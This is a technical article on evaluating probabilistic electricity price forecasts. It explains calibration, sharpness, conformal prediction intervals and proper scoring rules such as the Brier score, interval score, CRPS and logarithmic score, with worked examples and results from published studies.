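Gneiting and colleagues use a set of artificial forecasters to explain how this can happen. Each day has a number μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an outcome, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. μ represents everything a forecaster could know in advance. For an electricity price, it might be how tight supply looks for the next day. In the table, N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b, and τ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

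| Forecaster | Forecast | Probabilistic calibration | Exceedance calibration | Marginal calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Sign-reversed | N(−μ, 1) | No | Yes | Yes |

Probabilistic calibration means that the PIT values are uniform in the long run, so it is what PIT histograms and quantile reliability diagrams check.

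Marginal calibration means that the average of the predictive distributions matches the long-run distribution of outcomes. In Germany, 6.5% of hourly prices were negative in 2025. If a forecaster's probabilities of a negative price averaged 10% over the year, the forecasts were not marginally calibrated.

Exceedance calibration compares the forecasts with the true distributions at each threshold x. Each time, the forecaster gives a probability F(x) to an outcome at or below x, and some value has this same cumulative probability under the true distribution. The forecasts are exceedance calibrated if, for every threshold x, these values average x over time. Checking this requires the true distributions, and Gneiting and colleagues know of no obvious way to do it with real data.

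The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution every day. An electricity forecaster could do the same by issuing last year's price distribution every day this year. If the market didn't change, the PIT histogram would be flat.

The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes in a second distribution that is one unit too high or too low. The errors on high and low days cancel exactly in the PIT histogram, but they make the average forecast more spread out than the outcomes.

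The sign-reversed forecaster, whom Gneiting and colleagues call "sign-biased", predicts a low outcome when a high one is likely, and the reverse. No trader would want these forecasts, but they are marginally calibrated because μ and −μ have the same distribution. They are also exceedance calibrated, since the daily discrepancies average out to zero. However, the 90% intervals would cover only about 54% of outcomes, so the PIT histogram clearly shows the miscalibration.

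The PIT histogram does not distinguish between the other three forecasters. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days for the ideal, climatological and unfocused forecasters, and all three histograms were essentially flat. The 90% intervals covered 90.0%, 90.7% and 90.1% of outcomes, respectively, even though the climatological forecaster's intervals were about 40% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

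The simulation also included a forecaster from Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), which warned meteorologists against reading too much into flat histograms. Gneiting and colleagues describe this forecaster as a master who assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's have a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. None of the students gives the correct distribution, but together they produce an almost perfectly flat histogram. The share of PIT values below any given level is within about 0.3 percentage points of the correct figure.

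Hamill also warned that a U-shaped histogram can come from a bias that changes with conditions, as well as from forecasts that are too narrow. The sign-reversed forecaster has such a bias, though its variance is exactly right. Widening its distributions would flatten the histogram without removing the bias. A price forecaster who is too low in winter and too high in summer could get the same U shape.

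### Calibration given what was known

Separate histograms would make the errors of each of Hamill's students easy to detect, because two would slope and the third would be humped. For real forecasts, calibration on average means that probabilities match frequencies over the whole test period. Conditional calibration means that they also match given what was known when the forecast was issued, such as the delivery hour, the season or the expected demand.

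The climatological forecaster's 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33. It covers 90% of outcomes over all days, but 98% on days when μ is 0 and 63% on days when μ is 2.

Electricity price forecasts can easily contain this kind of error. In Britain in 2023 and 2024, negative prices occurred only when the forecast residual load was low. A forecaster who gave every hour the same small chance of a negative price could match their overall frequency yet have the wrong probability for every hour. Steinbakk and colleagues describe a similar effect at high prices. Nord Pool's supply curve is mostly flat but becomes steep at high volumes, where the remaining plants are expensive. The same error in predicted volume therefore changes the price only slightly on the flat part but a great deal on the steep part. If a method uses the same spread everywhere, its intervals will be too wide on ordinary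 days and too narrow when supply is tight.

Traders need conditional calibration because they make decisions one day at a time. Suppose a retailer sets aside enough cash each evening to cover the forecast 0.95 quantile of the next day's price. If prices exceed that quantile 15% of the time in winter, the retailer will often run short then, even if the summer quantiles are too high.

Tests on the whole year can easily fail to detect such a pattern. Suppose the forecaster with 37 misses in a year had 33 of them in the 182 days of the winter half and 4 in the 183 days of the summer half. The Kupiec statistic for the year is still 0.01. If the misses were otherwise random, about six would come the day after another miss, and the independence statistic would be about 1.5, also a pass. But separate Kupiec tests give 11.1 for the winter half and 17.6 for the summer half, both clear failures.

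It is hard to decide how to split forecasts into groups for testing calibration. Gneiting and colleagues define a strict version, complete probabilistic calibration, which requires uniform PIT values in every subsequence of the forecasts. Nobody can test every subsequence, and even a modest number of groups leaves few observations in each. Splitting a year of hourly prices by 24 hours, four seasons and three levels of expected demand gives 288 groups with about 30 prices each. A 90% interval should miss about three times in each group, and any number of misses from one to six would pass the Kupiec test. A perfect forecaster would still fail in roughly 20 of the groups by chance. Because a researcher who searches through enough groups will find some that look bad, it is best to choose the groups before seeing the results.

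Regression makes better use of the data than dividing it into tiny groups. The researcher codes each miss as 1 and each hit as 0, then regresses this series on the hour, the season, expected demand and anything else known before the auction. If the forecasts are conditionally calibrated, none of these variables should help predict a miss. However, the regression detects only patterns that the chosen variables can capture.

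In either approach, the variables must have been known in advance. Testing only the hours in which the price turned out to be very high would make even the ideal forecaster's predictions look too low, because prices in those hours exceeded the upper quantiles of the forecasts disproportionately often. A fair test could use the hours in which forecasts of demand, wind and solar output pointed to tight supply, whether or not the price then spiked.

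## What is sharpness, and what does better coverage cost?

Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive distribution is. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster was less sharp than the ideal forecaster. Its 90% intervals had the right coverage but were about 40% wider. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so a trader can measure it before the auction.

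### Measuring sharpness

The usual measure of sharpness is the average width of the prediction intervals. For the invented winter hour, the 50% interval is 31 EUR/MWh wide (66 to 97) and the 90% interval is 125 EUR/MWh wide. Reporting widths at several levels is best, because a method can be sharp in the middle of the distribution and not in the tails. Kath and Ziel (2019) give an example from Nord Pool in the second half of 2013 in *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations*. QRA and a method that added past errors to a machine-learning forecast both had 50% intervals with an average width of 2.1 EUR/MWh, but the 90% intervals averaged 6.2 EUR/MWh for QRA and 8.3 for the other method.

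The standard deviation measures the spread of the whole distribution. For a normal distribution, it gives the same information as the width of the 90% interval, which is always 3.29 standard deviations. A long upper tail can increase the standard deviation much more than the width. Suppose a forecast has a mean of 80 EUR/MWh and a standard deviation of 30, and the forecaster moves 1% of the probability to a price of 2,000. The standard deviation rises to about 193, but the 90% interval hardly changes. If the forecast is a list of quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95, calculating the standard deviation requires assumptions about the tails.

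As with MAE, both figures depend on how volatile the market was, so they are useful only for comparing forecasts of the same hours.

### Why calibration comes first

Choosing forecasters on sharpness first would favour the most overconfident. A forecaster who gave an interval from 79 to 81 EUR/MWh for every hour would rank first on sharpness, but almost every price would fall outside the interval. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means ruling out forecasters whose probabilities don't match the outcomes and then choosing the sharpest of the rest.

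They conjecture that this goal is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. A weaker version of the conjecture is that any sufficiently calibrated forecaster is at least as spread out as the ideal one. Correct average coverage alone does not make a forecaster sufficiently calibrated. In the gas plant example, prices are normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 on calm days and 40 on uncertain days. Suppose the two kinds of day are equally common, and three forecasters all centre their 90% intervals on 80.

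| Forecaster | Calm day: width (coverage) | Uncertain day: width (coverage) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on both days | 32.9 (90%) | 131.6 (90%) | 82.2 |
| Same interval every day | 102.5 (100%) | 102.5 (80%) | 102.5 |
| Too wide on calm days, too narrow on uncertain ones | 43.4 (97%) | 109.8 (83%) | 76.6 |

All three have an average coverage of 90%, but the sharpest is not the one with the correct distributions. Prices are more concentrated on calm days, so widening the interval by a euro on those days gains more coverage than narrowing it by a euro on uncertain days loses. A forecaster can use this to cut the average width by 7%, but the intervals then miss 17% of outcomes on uncertain days, when a trader most needs them. Gneiting and colleagues note that none of their three kinds of calibration is enough on its own to support even the weaker conjecture. Checking coverage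 separately for groups of days chosen in advance would reveal the problem, as would the interval score, which combines width with a penalty for misses.

The forecaster with the same interval every day lacks resolution, which Maciejowska and colleagues define as how much the predictive distribution varies over time. In practice, resolution is the ability to tell risky hours from quiet ones. It is not the same as sharpness: the forecaster who always says 79 to 81 is extremely sharp and has no resolution. Maciejowska and colleagues add that the two are equivalent when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. One way to see the connection is to split up the variance of the price. If each forecast is correct given the information behind it, then:

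Variance of prices = average predictive variance + variance of the predictive means

The left side is fixed, so the average variance can fall only if the forecast means vary more from day to day. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the outcomes have a variance of 2. The ideal forecaster has an average variance of 1, and its means also have a variance of 1. The climatological forecaster has an average variance of 2, and its mean never changes. When the means are constant, as in the table, better information about the spread reduces the average width instead, from 102.5 to 82.2.

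### Repairing coverage with conformal prediction

Many forecasting methods produce intervals that are too narrow. Conformal prediction corrects them using the errors on past days that the model has not seen. The steps for one delivery hour are:

1. Fit the forecasting model to some of the past days and hold out the other n days.
2. Produce an interval for each held-out day and calculate a score, which is the larger of (lower bound − price) and (price − upper bound). The score is positive if the price fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside.
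3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1) times the nominal level, rounded up.
4. For the next forecast, lower the lower bound and raise the upper bound by that amount.

The method also works with a point forecast, which is simply an interval of zero width. The score is then the absolute error.

Suppose a forecaster has nine held-out days and wants 80% intervals:

| Day | Interval (EUR/MWh) | Price | Score |
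|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 to 95 | 82 | −13 |
| 2 | 55 to 90 | 97 | 7 |
| 3 | 70 to 110 | 75 | −5 |
| 4 | 40 to 80 | 66 | −14 |
| 5 | 52 to 92 | 48 | 4 |
| 6 | 65 to 120 | 129 | 9 |
| 7 | 58 to 98 | 90 | −8 |
| 8 | 75 to 130 | 151 | 21 |
| 9 | 50 to 85 | 83 | −2 |

Only five of the nine prices fell inside their intervals. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 9. If the model's next interval is 60 to 105, moving each end out by 9 gives 51 to 114, which is 40% wider. If the eighth score had been negative, the adjustment would have narrowed the interval.

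The guarantee behind this rule assumes only that the nine past scores and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. The next score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places. The price falls inside the adjusted interval if its score is among the lowest eight, so the probability is 8/10. This holds for any price distribution and any model, however bad. In general, with n past scores, the coverage is at least the nominal level and, if there are no ties, at most 1/(n + 1) above it.

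However, this is an average over all the held-out samples the forecaster might have had. The true coverage of the adjusted intervals varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for samples of nine days and about 3 points for samples of 182 days.

The coverage is also an average over all market conditions, and the forecaster in the example adds the same 9 EUR/MWh in all of them. Agrawal and O'Sullivan point out that the guarantee does not apply separately to each delivery hour or price range. In their British data, a conformal adjustment corrected the average coverage but still left most price spikes outside the intervals.

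Kath and Ziel try to make the margin depend on conditions. They train a second model to predict the size of the point forecast's error, divide each past error by its predicted size, and sort the resulting ratios. The margin for a new day is the chosen ratio times that day's predicted error. With a ratio of 1.6, the margin is 8 EUR/MWh when the predicted error is 5 EUR/MWh and 32 when it is 20.

Their intervals are still symmetric around the point forecast. *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues, 2024) starts from forecast quantiles and corrects each bound separately, allowing a 10% miss rate on each side of an 80% interval. In the example, k is 9 for each bound, so the forecaster uses the largest score on each side, which is 4 for the lower bound and 21 for the upper. The interval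 becomes 56 to 126. This suits a market where upward surprises are larger than downward ones.

### When prices change

Electricity prices fit the assumption of exchangeability poorly. If the held-out days come from a quiet period and the standard deviation of the errors then doubles, a 90% interval will cover only about 59% of prices, assuming normal errors. Kath and Ziel assign past days to the training and held-out sets at random, so that both sets contain every season. The two sets then resemble each other, but tomorrow's prices may still differ from both. They warn against using the method on series with strong structural breaks. On the GEFCom2014 competition data, their 90% conformal intervals covered only 85.4% to 87.7% of prices.

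One response is to keep the held-out set recent by adding each new day and dropping the oldest. Brusaferri and colleagues use the latest 182 days. A shorter window adapts faster but makes the margin erratic. With 20 days, for example, the margin for a 90% interval is just the second-largest score.

*Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) tests two more elaborate methods designed for time series. Ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) fit many copies of a model to resampled data, average their forecasts and use their errors to set the interval's margin, so the forecaster doesn't have to set days aside for calibration. Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI) uses recent errors to predict the quantiles of the next error, so the intervals can widen after a run of large errors.

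Another response is to adjust the margins after each auction. Brusaferri and colleagues raise the margin for a bound if the price fell beyond that bound and lower it otherwise. For a target miss rate of 10% per bound, a miss raises the margin by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, where η sets the speed of adjustment. The rises and falls cancel only if one day in ten is a miss. A second term corrects for any accumulated surplus or shortage of misses. The long-run coverage then reaches its target even if the scores are not exchangeable. This guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so intervals that are far too narrow for a month and far too wide for the next nine could also satisfy it.

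### What better coverage cost in practice

Kath and Ziel compared their method with QRA on 182 days of Nord Pool prices. These are the results for 90% intervals. The interval score is in EUR/MWh, and lower is better.

| Method | Coverage | Average width (EUR/MWh) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRA | 80.9% | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| Conformal, support vector machine | 90.3% | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Conformal, nearest neighbours | 90.0% | 7.7 | 11.2 |
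| Conformal, penalised linear regression | 89.5% | 7.7 | 10.8 |

The conformal intervals were 8% to 24% wider than those of QRA. If errors were normally distributed, raising coverage from 80.9% to 90% would require intervals about 26% wider, so the support vector machine gained coverage with relatively little extra width. It was also the only one of the three to beat QRA on the interval score.

The comparison is a little unfair to QRA because Kath and Ziel fitted it to only eight weeks of data for each hour. Only about three prices in such a sample fall beyond each end of a 90% interval, so the outer quantiles are hard to estimate. On the GEFCom2014 data, QRA had a better interval score than any of the conformal methods.

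Better coverage doesn't always require wider intervals. Kath and Ziel made 90% intervals for Nord Pool prices by adding ordinary past errors to a support vector machine forecast. These intervals covered 93.3% of prices and were 8.3 EUR/MWh wide. Conformal intervals around the same forecast had coverage closer to 90% and were about a fifth narrower.

Brusaferri and colleagues started from a stronger forecaster, an ensemble of four DDNNs. They tested it on German prices from June 2019 to the end of 2020, with these results for 80% intervals:

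| Method | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| DDNN ensemble | 74% | 17.52 |
| With conformal adjustment | 77% | 17.30 |
| With conformal adjustment and feedback | 80% | 17.18 |
| Point forecast with conformal margin | 79% | 20.27 |

The full adjustment restored the target coverage and improved the interval score by about 2%, so the gain from fewer misses outweighed any extra width. In the northern Italian price zone, coverage rose from 77% to 80% with almost no change in the score. In the centre-north zone, a version with normal distributions was overdispersed, and the adjustment reduced its coverage from 85% to 81% while improving its score.

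The point forecast with a conformal margin has nearly the right coverage in Germany, but its interval score is 18% worse than that of the fully adjusted ensemble. Its MAE is only about 3% higher, so errors in the centre of the forecast can't explain much of the gap. The gap probably comes mainly from a lack of resolution, since its intervals have almost the same width from one day to the next.

The Irish results depend heavily on the underlying model. O'Connor and colleagues used data from 2019 to 2022 and applied each method to four models. These are the interval scores for the day-ahead market:

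| Model | Quantile regression | EnbPI | SPCI | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 57.02 | 51.47 | 56.16 | 54.33 |
| LEAR | 61.97 | 37.37 | 35.06 | 39.37 |
| LightGBM | 29.87 | 32.76 | 31.31 | 29.79 |
| Random forest | 33.70 | 32.14 | 31.65 | 29.99 |
| Mean | 45.64 | 38.43 | 38.55 | 38.37 |

The last column is for an ensemble that averages the interval bounds of the other three methods. O'Connor and colleagues give the mean for quantile regression as 42.94, but their four scores average 45.64. Most of conformal prediction's clear lead in the means comes from LEAR, where quantile regression did very badly. Without LEAR, EnbPI's lead over quantile regression shrinks from 7.2 to 1.4. With LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, both conformal methods had better coverage than quantile regression but worse scores. The conformal intervals were wider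 for less accurate models, whereas the width of the quantile regression intervals had little to do with accuracy.

O'Connor and colleagues repeated the test in the Irish balancing market, where the grid operator corrects last-minute mismatches between supply and demand. Prices there are more volatile than in the day-ahead market. The conformal methods again had better coverage, but their mean interval scores (119.25 for EnbPI and 123.77 for SPCI) were worse than quantile regression's (118.42). Quantile regression was already much closer to its target coverage than in the day-ahead market, so widening the intervals prevented too few misses to justify the extra width.

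## How does a proper scoring rule reward an honest forecast?

A scoring rule, such as the interval score, is a function S(F, y) that scores a forecast F against the observed price y. Lower scores are better, and researchers rank forecasters by their average score over a test period. The choice of scoring rule matters because some rules give a better average score to forecasters who report something other than what they believe.

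### The definition

Suppose a forecaster believes that the price has distribution G but can report any distribution F. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of that report, meaning the average of S(F, y) when y comes from G. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard reference, which a statistics journal published in 2007, call a scoring rule proper if

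S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G

Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a lower expected score than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality is reversed.

Propriety matters even if nobody intends to cheat. A forecaster who reports the true distribution will have the best average score under a proper rule in the long run, whatever rivals report. With an improper rule, a researcher could reject the correct model in favour of a wrong one.

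### Measures that a forecaster can game

Scoring intervals by width alone is improper, because a forecaster who always reported 79 to 81 EUR/MWh would beat an honest one. Coverage error, the gap between actual and nominal coverage, is just as easy to game. A forecaster who has to issue 90% intervals can report one wide enough to contain any price on nine days out of ten, and an absurd one, such as 9,000 to 9,001 EUR/MWh, on the tenth. The coverage error is then zero, even though the intervals contain no information about the price.

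A score that combines width and misses can still reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose the score is the width of the interval plus a fixed penalty of 100 for a miss, so lower is better, and prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh on calm days and 40 on uncertain ones. On a calm day, the best interval is about 33 EUR/MWh wide, almost the same as the correct 90% interval. On an uncertain day, the correct 90% interval has an expected score of about 142, while an interval of zero width scores 100. The forecaster therefore does best on uncertain days by forecasting a single price, as if certain of it. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a version of this problem that Casella, Hwang and Robert analysed in 1993, in which an interval that shrank to a point in the most uncertain cases scored better than the standard one.

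Measures for whole distributions can have the same fault. One such measure scores a forecast by the probability density it gave to the observed value. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest of North America. Each forecast was a normal distribution centred on the average of five weather-model runs, with a standard deviation k times that of the runs. The typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread of the runs, so k should have been well above 1. The average density was highest at k = 0.05, which amounts to claiming near certainty. The probability of a value within one millibar of the outcome, a measure that meteorologists had used in practice, was highest at k = 0.02. Four proper scores were best at values of k between 1.62 and 2.41.

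### Scoring the probability of an event

A forecast of whether the price will be negative needs only a probability p. Its Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the price is negative and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is q, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The report p appears only in the last term, which is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The square is essential because if the score were the absolute difference |p − o|, a forecaster who saw a 10% chance of a negative price would expect a score of 0.18 from reporting 0.1 and only 0.10 from reporting zero. Under the Brier score, the expected score is 0.09 for the honest report and 0.10 for reporting zero.

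Differences in Brier score are small for rare events. In Germany in 2025, when 6.5% of hourly prices were negative, a forecaster who gave every hour a 6.5% chance of a negative price would have scored 0.061, and one who gave every hour a 0% chance would have scored 0.065.

An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which forms an arch when plotted against q. A forecaster who reports a fixed p has an expected score of p² + (1 − 2p)q, which is a straight line in q. The line touches the arch at q = p and lies above it everywhere else, so a false report always gives a higher, and therefore worse, expected score. The tangent lines of any other curve that bends downwards throughout define a different strictly proper score in the same way. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the general result for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and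 Raftery with the complete version.

The Brier score can also be read as the cost of bad decisions. Suppose a wind farm would lose 1 by running through a negative price, and its operator can avoid this by paying c to shut down. An operator who trusts the forecast shuts down if p, the forecast probability of a negative price, is greater than c. If the price then stays positive, the operator has wasted c. If the operator keeps running and the price turns negative, the avoidable loss is 1 − c. The Brier score is twice the avoidable loss averaged over all values of c between 0 and 1. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, gives Schervish's general formula, in which each proper score for an event corresponds to a different weighting of c. The logarithmic score, for example, puts much more weight on values of c near 0 and 1.

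### Scoring quantiles and intervals

The pinball loss of a quantile forecast r at level τ is:

- τ(y − r) if the price y is at or above r
- (1 − τ)(r − y) if the price is below r

In the invented winter hour, the 0.95 quantile was 160 EUR/MWh. A price of 130 gives a loss of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and a price of 190 gives 0.95 × 30 = 28.5.

To prove that the true quantile has the lowest expected loss, let t be that quantile and suppose the forecaster reports a lower number r. The extra loss from reporting r instead of t depends on the price:

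| Price | Extra loss |
|---|---|
| At or below r | −(1 − τ)(t − r) |
| Between r and t | −(1 − τ)(t − r) + (y − r) |
| At or above t | τ(t − r) |

The price is below t with probability τ and above it with probability 1 − τ. The terms containing t − r therefore have an expected value of −τ(1 − τ)(t − r) + (1 − τ)τ(t − r), which is zero. This leaves only the term y − r, which is always positive. A report below the true quantile therefore raises the expected loss if there is any chance of a price between r and t. The argument for a report above t is the same with the signs reversed.

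Gneiting and Raftery prove more generally that the score remains proper if the researcher applies the same increasing function to both the price and the quantile, such as one that compresses price spikes. The function changes how much each error counts, but the true quantile is still the best report. Adding up the losses at several levels also gives a proper score for a list of quantiles.

A prediction interval is a pair of quantiles, so its score can use the same losses. For an interval from l to u with a promised miss rate m, the interval score is:

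(u − l) + (2/m) × (distance from the price to the interval)

The interval score is the width of the interval plus 2/m times the distance by which the price falls outside it, where m is the probability the forecast assigns to prices outside the interval. For a 90% interval, m is 0.1, so each EUR/MWh outside adds 20 to the score. The winter hour's interval ran from 35 to 160 EUR/MWh, which gives a score of 125 if the price is 130 and 125 + 20 × 30 = 725 if it is 190. The score equals 2/m times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true quantiles.

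Unlike a fixed penalty, this one grows with the size of the miss. If the standard deviation of the price is four times as large, the correct interval is four times as wide, and the average miss is also four times as large. A forecaster therefore can no longer improve the expected score by shrinking the interval on uncertain days. In the earlier comparison of three forecasters with 90% coverage, the correct forecaster has the lowest, and therefore best, expected interval score at 103.1, compared with 108.8 for the one with the smallest average width and 140.4 for the one with the same interval every day.

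Gneiting and Raftery found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a series with changing volatility. They compared the true 95% intervals with intervals designed to be as narrow as possible on average while keeping 95% coverage. The intervals in the second set collapsed to a point when volatility was highest. They were narrower on average (3.79 against 4.00) and had the right coverage, but their interval score was worse (10.64 against 9.55).

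### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the price is at or below the threshold x, and 0 otherwise. F(x) is the forecast probability of that event, so the expression inside the integral is a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold. Because the thresholds are prices, the result is in EUR/MWh. A researcher can also give some thresholds more weight, for example to focus on price spikes.

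Applying the formula for the expected Brier score at each threshold gives:

Expected CRPS = ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx + ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The first term is the score an honest forecaster expects. The second is the amount that misreporting adds to the expected score, and it is zero only if F and G are the same. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

A point forecast x₀ is a cumulative distribution F that jumps from 0 to 1 at x₀. If the price turns out to be y, F(x) and 1{y ≤ x} differ only for thresholds between x₀ and y, where the squared difference is 1. The integral is therefore the distance between x₀ and y, so the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, |y − x₀|, and point and probabilistic forecasts can be compared directly. In Lipiecki and Weron's Polish tests, the CRPS of the DDNN's full distributions was 27% lower than the MAE of its medians.

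The CRPS is also twice the integral of the pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. Each quantile below the observed price y has a pinball loss equal to its level τ times its distance from y. That distance can be divided into thin slices of price. A slice at x is part of the distance for every quantile at or below x, whose levels run from 0 to F(x). The slice therefore contributes the integral of τ from 0 to F(x), which is F(x)²/2, or half of the F(x)² it contributes to the CRPS. Above y, each slice contributes (1 − F(x))²/2, which is again half of its contribution to the CRPS.

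For simulated prices, another form is more convenient:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the drawn prices and the observed price. Alone, it would be improper, because a forecaster could minimise it by putting all the probability on the median. The second term corrects this by rewarding the forecast's spread.

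### The logarithmic score

If the forecast has a density f, its logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where lower is better. Reporting f when the true density is g raises the expected score by the average of ln(g(y)/f(y)) over prices y drawn from g. Since ln z is never greater than z − 1, the average of ln(f/g) is at most the average of f/g − 1, which is at most zero because both densities integrate to 1. Reversing the sign shows that the increase is never negative. It is zero only if the two densities are the same, except on sets of prices with zero probability.

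The logarithmic score uses only the density at the observed price. If the price is 130 EUR/MWh, a forecaster gets no credit for having put a lot of probability on 125 to 129, whereas the CRPS gives credit for near misses. Some statisticians consider it an advantage that the score ignores prices that did not occur. It is essentially the only proper score with this property.

The logarithmic score has several practical problems for electricity prices. A list of quantiles has no density until the researcher decides how to fill the gaps and extend the tails. A density of zero at the observed price gives an infinite score. Even when the score is finite, a few hours can have a large influence on the average. Suppose a forecaster uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh, and one hourly price in the year is 500 EUR/MWh away from the mean. That hour adds about 0.14 to the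 year's average logarithmic score, almost half as much as doubling the standard deviation in every hour would. It adds about 0.06 EUR/MWh to the average CRPS, about a sixteenth as much as the doubling would.

The tendency of prices to land exactly on round numbers causes another difficulty. A forecaster could put 1% of the probability into a spike around zero, and narrow the spike until its density was as high as desired. This would give an extremely good score whenever the price was exactly zero, and would worsen the score only slightly in all other hours. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge with discrete target values. Scores based on the cumulative distribution, such as the CRPS, avoid it.

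### Four forecasts with the same mean

Suppose the true price distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh. Four forecasters all report the correct mean, but with different standard deviations s. The expected scores follow from the formulas above:

- CRPS: √(2/π) × √(s² + 100) − s/√π
- Logarithmic score: ln s + 100/(2s²), leaving out a constant of about 0.92

| Forecast standard deviation | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
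|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 0% | 7.98 | Infinite |
| 5 | 59% | 6.10 | 3.61 |
| 10 (correct) | 90% | 5.64 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 6.56 | 3.12 |

The correct forecaster has the lowest expected value on both scores, as propriety requires, but does not score best every day. The overconfident forecaster with a standard deviation of 5 gets a lower CRPS than the correct one whenever the price is within about 6 EUR/MWh of the mean, which happens on 45% of days.

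CRPS and the logarithmic score rank the two wrong spreads differently. Halving the standard deviation adds 0.46 to the expected CRPS and doubling it adds 0.92, so CRPS ranks the overconfident forecaster above the underconfident one. Halving adds 0.81 to the expected logarithmic score and doubling adds 0.32, so the logarithmic score ranks the underconfident forecaster higher.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that the CRPS result is general. Their proof starts from the penalty for misreporting, ∫ (F − G)² dx, which stays the same if the forecast and the truth swap places. Reporting a spread of 20 when the true spread is 10 therefore incurs the same penalty as reporting 10 when the true spread is 20. The second mistake halves the spread, but on a price scale twice as large. Because CRPS penalties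 grow in proportion to the scale, doubling a given spread incurs exactly twice the penalty of halving it. The argument works for any shape of distribution and for other factors, so tripling the spread incurs three times the penalty of dividing it by three.

With the logarithmic score, the direction of the asymmetry depends on the distribution's shape. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the score penalizes overstating the spread less than understating it for several common families, including the normal, Laplace and gamma distributions. The reverse holds for the inverse gamma distribution, and the two penalties are equal for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The pattern in the table may therefore not hold for every electricity price distribution.

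These asymmetries can change rankings. Among ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in the United States, Buchweitz and colleagues found that the four with the widest distributions ranked an average of two places higher on the logarithmic score than on CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher on CRPS. They found a similar pattern in a competition to forecast retail sales. Gneiting and Raftery also found a difference in their air pressure data, where the best spread factor was 2.41 for the logarithmic score and 1.62 for CRPS. They attribute the higher value to cases in which the weather-model runs almost agreed with each other but were wrong.

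No electricity forecaster knows the true distribution, so every comparison is between forecasts that are wrong in different ways. Many studies rank forecasts only by CRPS, which penalises overconfidence somewhat lightly. In the table, the forecaster with a standard deviation of 5 has 90% intervals that miss 41% of prices, yet its CRPS is only 8% worse than the best possible. Hirsch and Ziel make the broader point that strict propriety does not guarantee symmetric penalties, a clear separation between good and bad forecasters, or a close match with the decision the forecast is meant to support.

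CRPS also gives more weight to volatile hours. A perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of 5.6 when the standard deviation is 10 and 22.6 when it is 40, and the same percentage error in the spread increases the expected score by four times as much. This may suit a trader with more money at stake in volatile hours. But a few volatile weeks can dominate a yearly average and, as with MAE, scores from different markets or years are not directly comparable. Halving the spread of a normal forecast worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.81 at any level of volatility. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality, and propose a version of the CRPS that does not depend on scale.

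### What if the forecaster may be wrong?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their full beliefs. Buchweitz and colleagues point out that a model's output is rarely a full statement of belief, because the forecaster usually knows that the model could be wrong. Suppose past prices had a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh around the forecast mean, but the forecaster thinks next year's standard deviation is equally likely to be 5 or 20. If the report has to be a normal distribution, the standard deviation with the best expected score is about 11.5 under the CRPS and about 14.6 under the logarithmic score.

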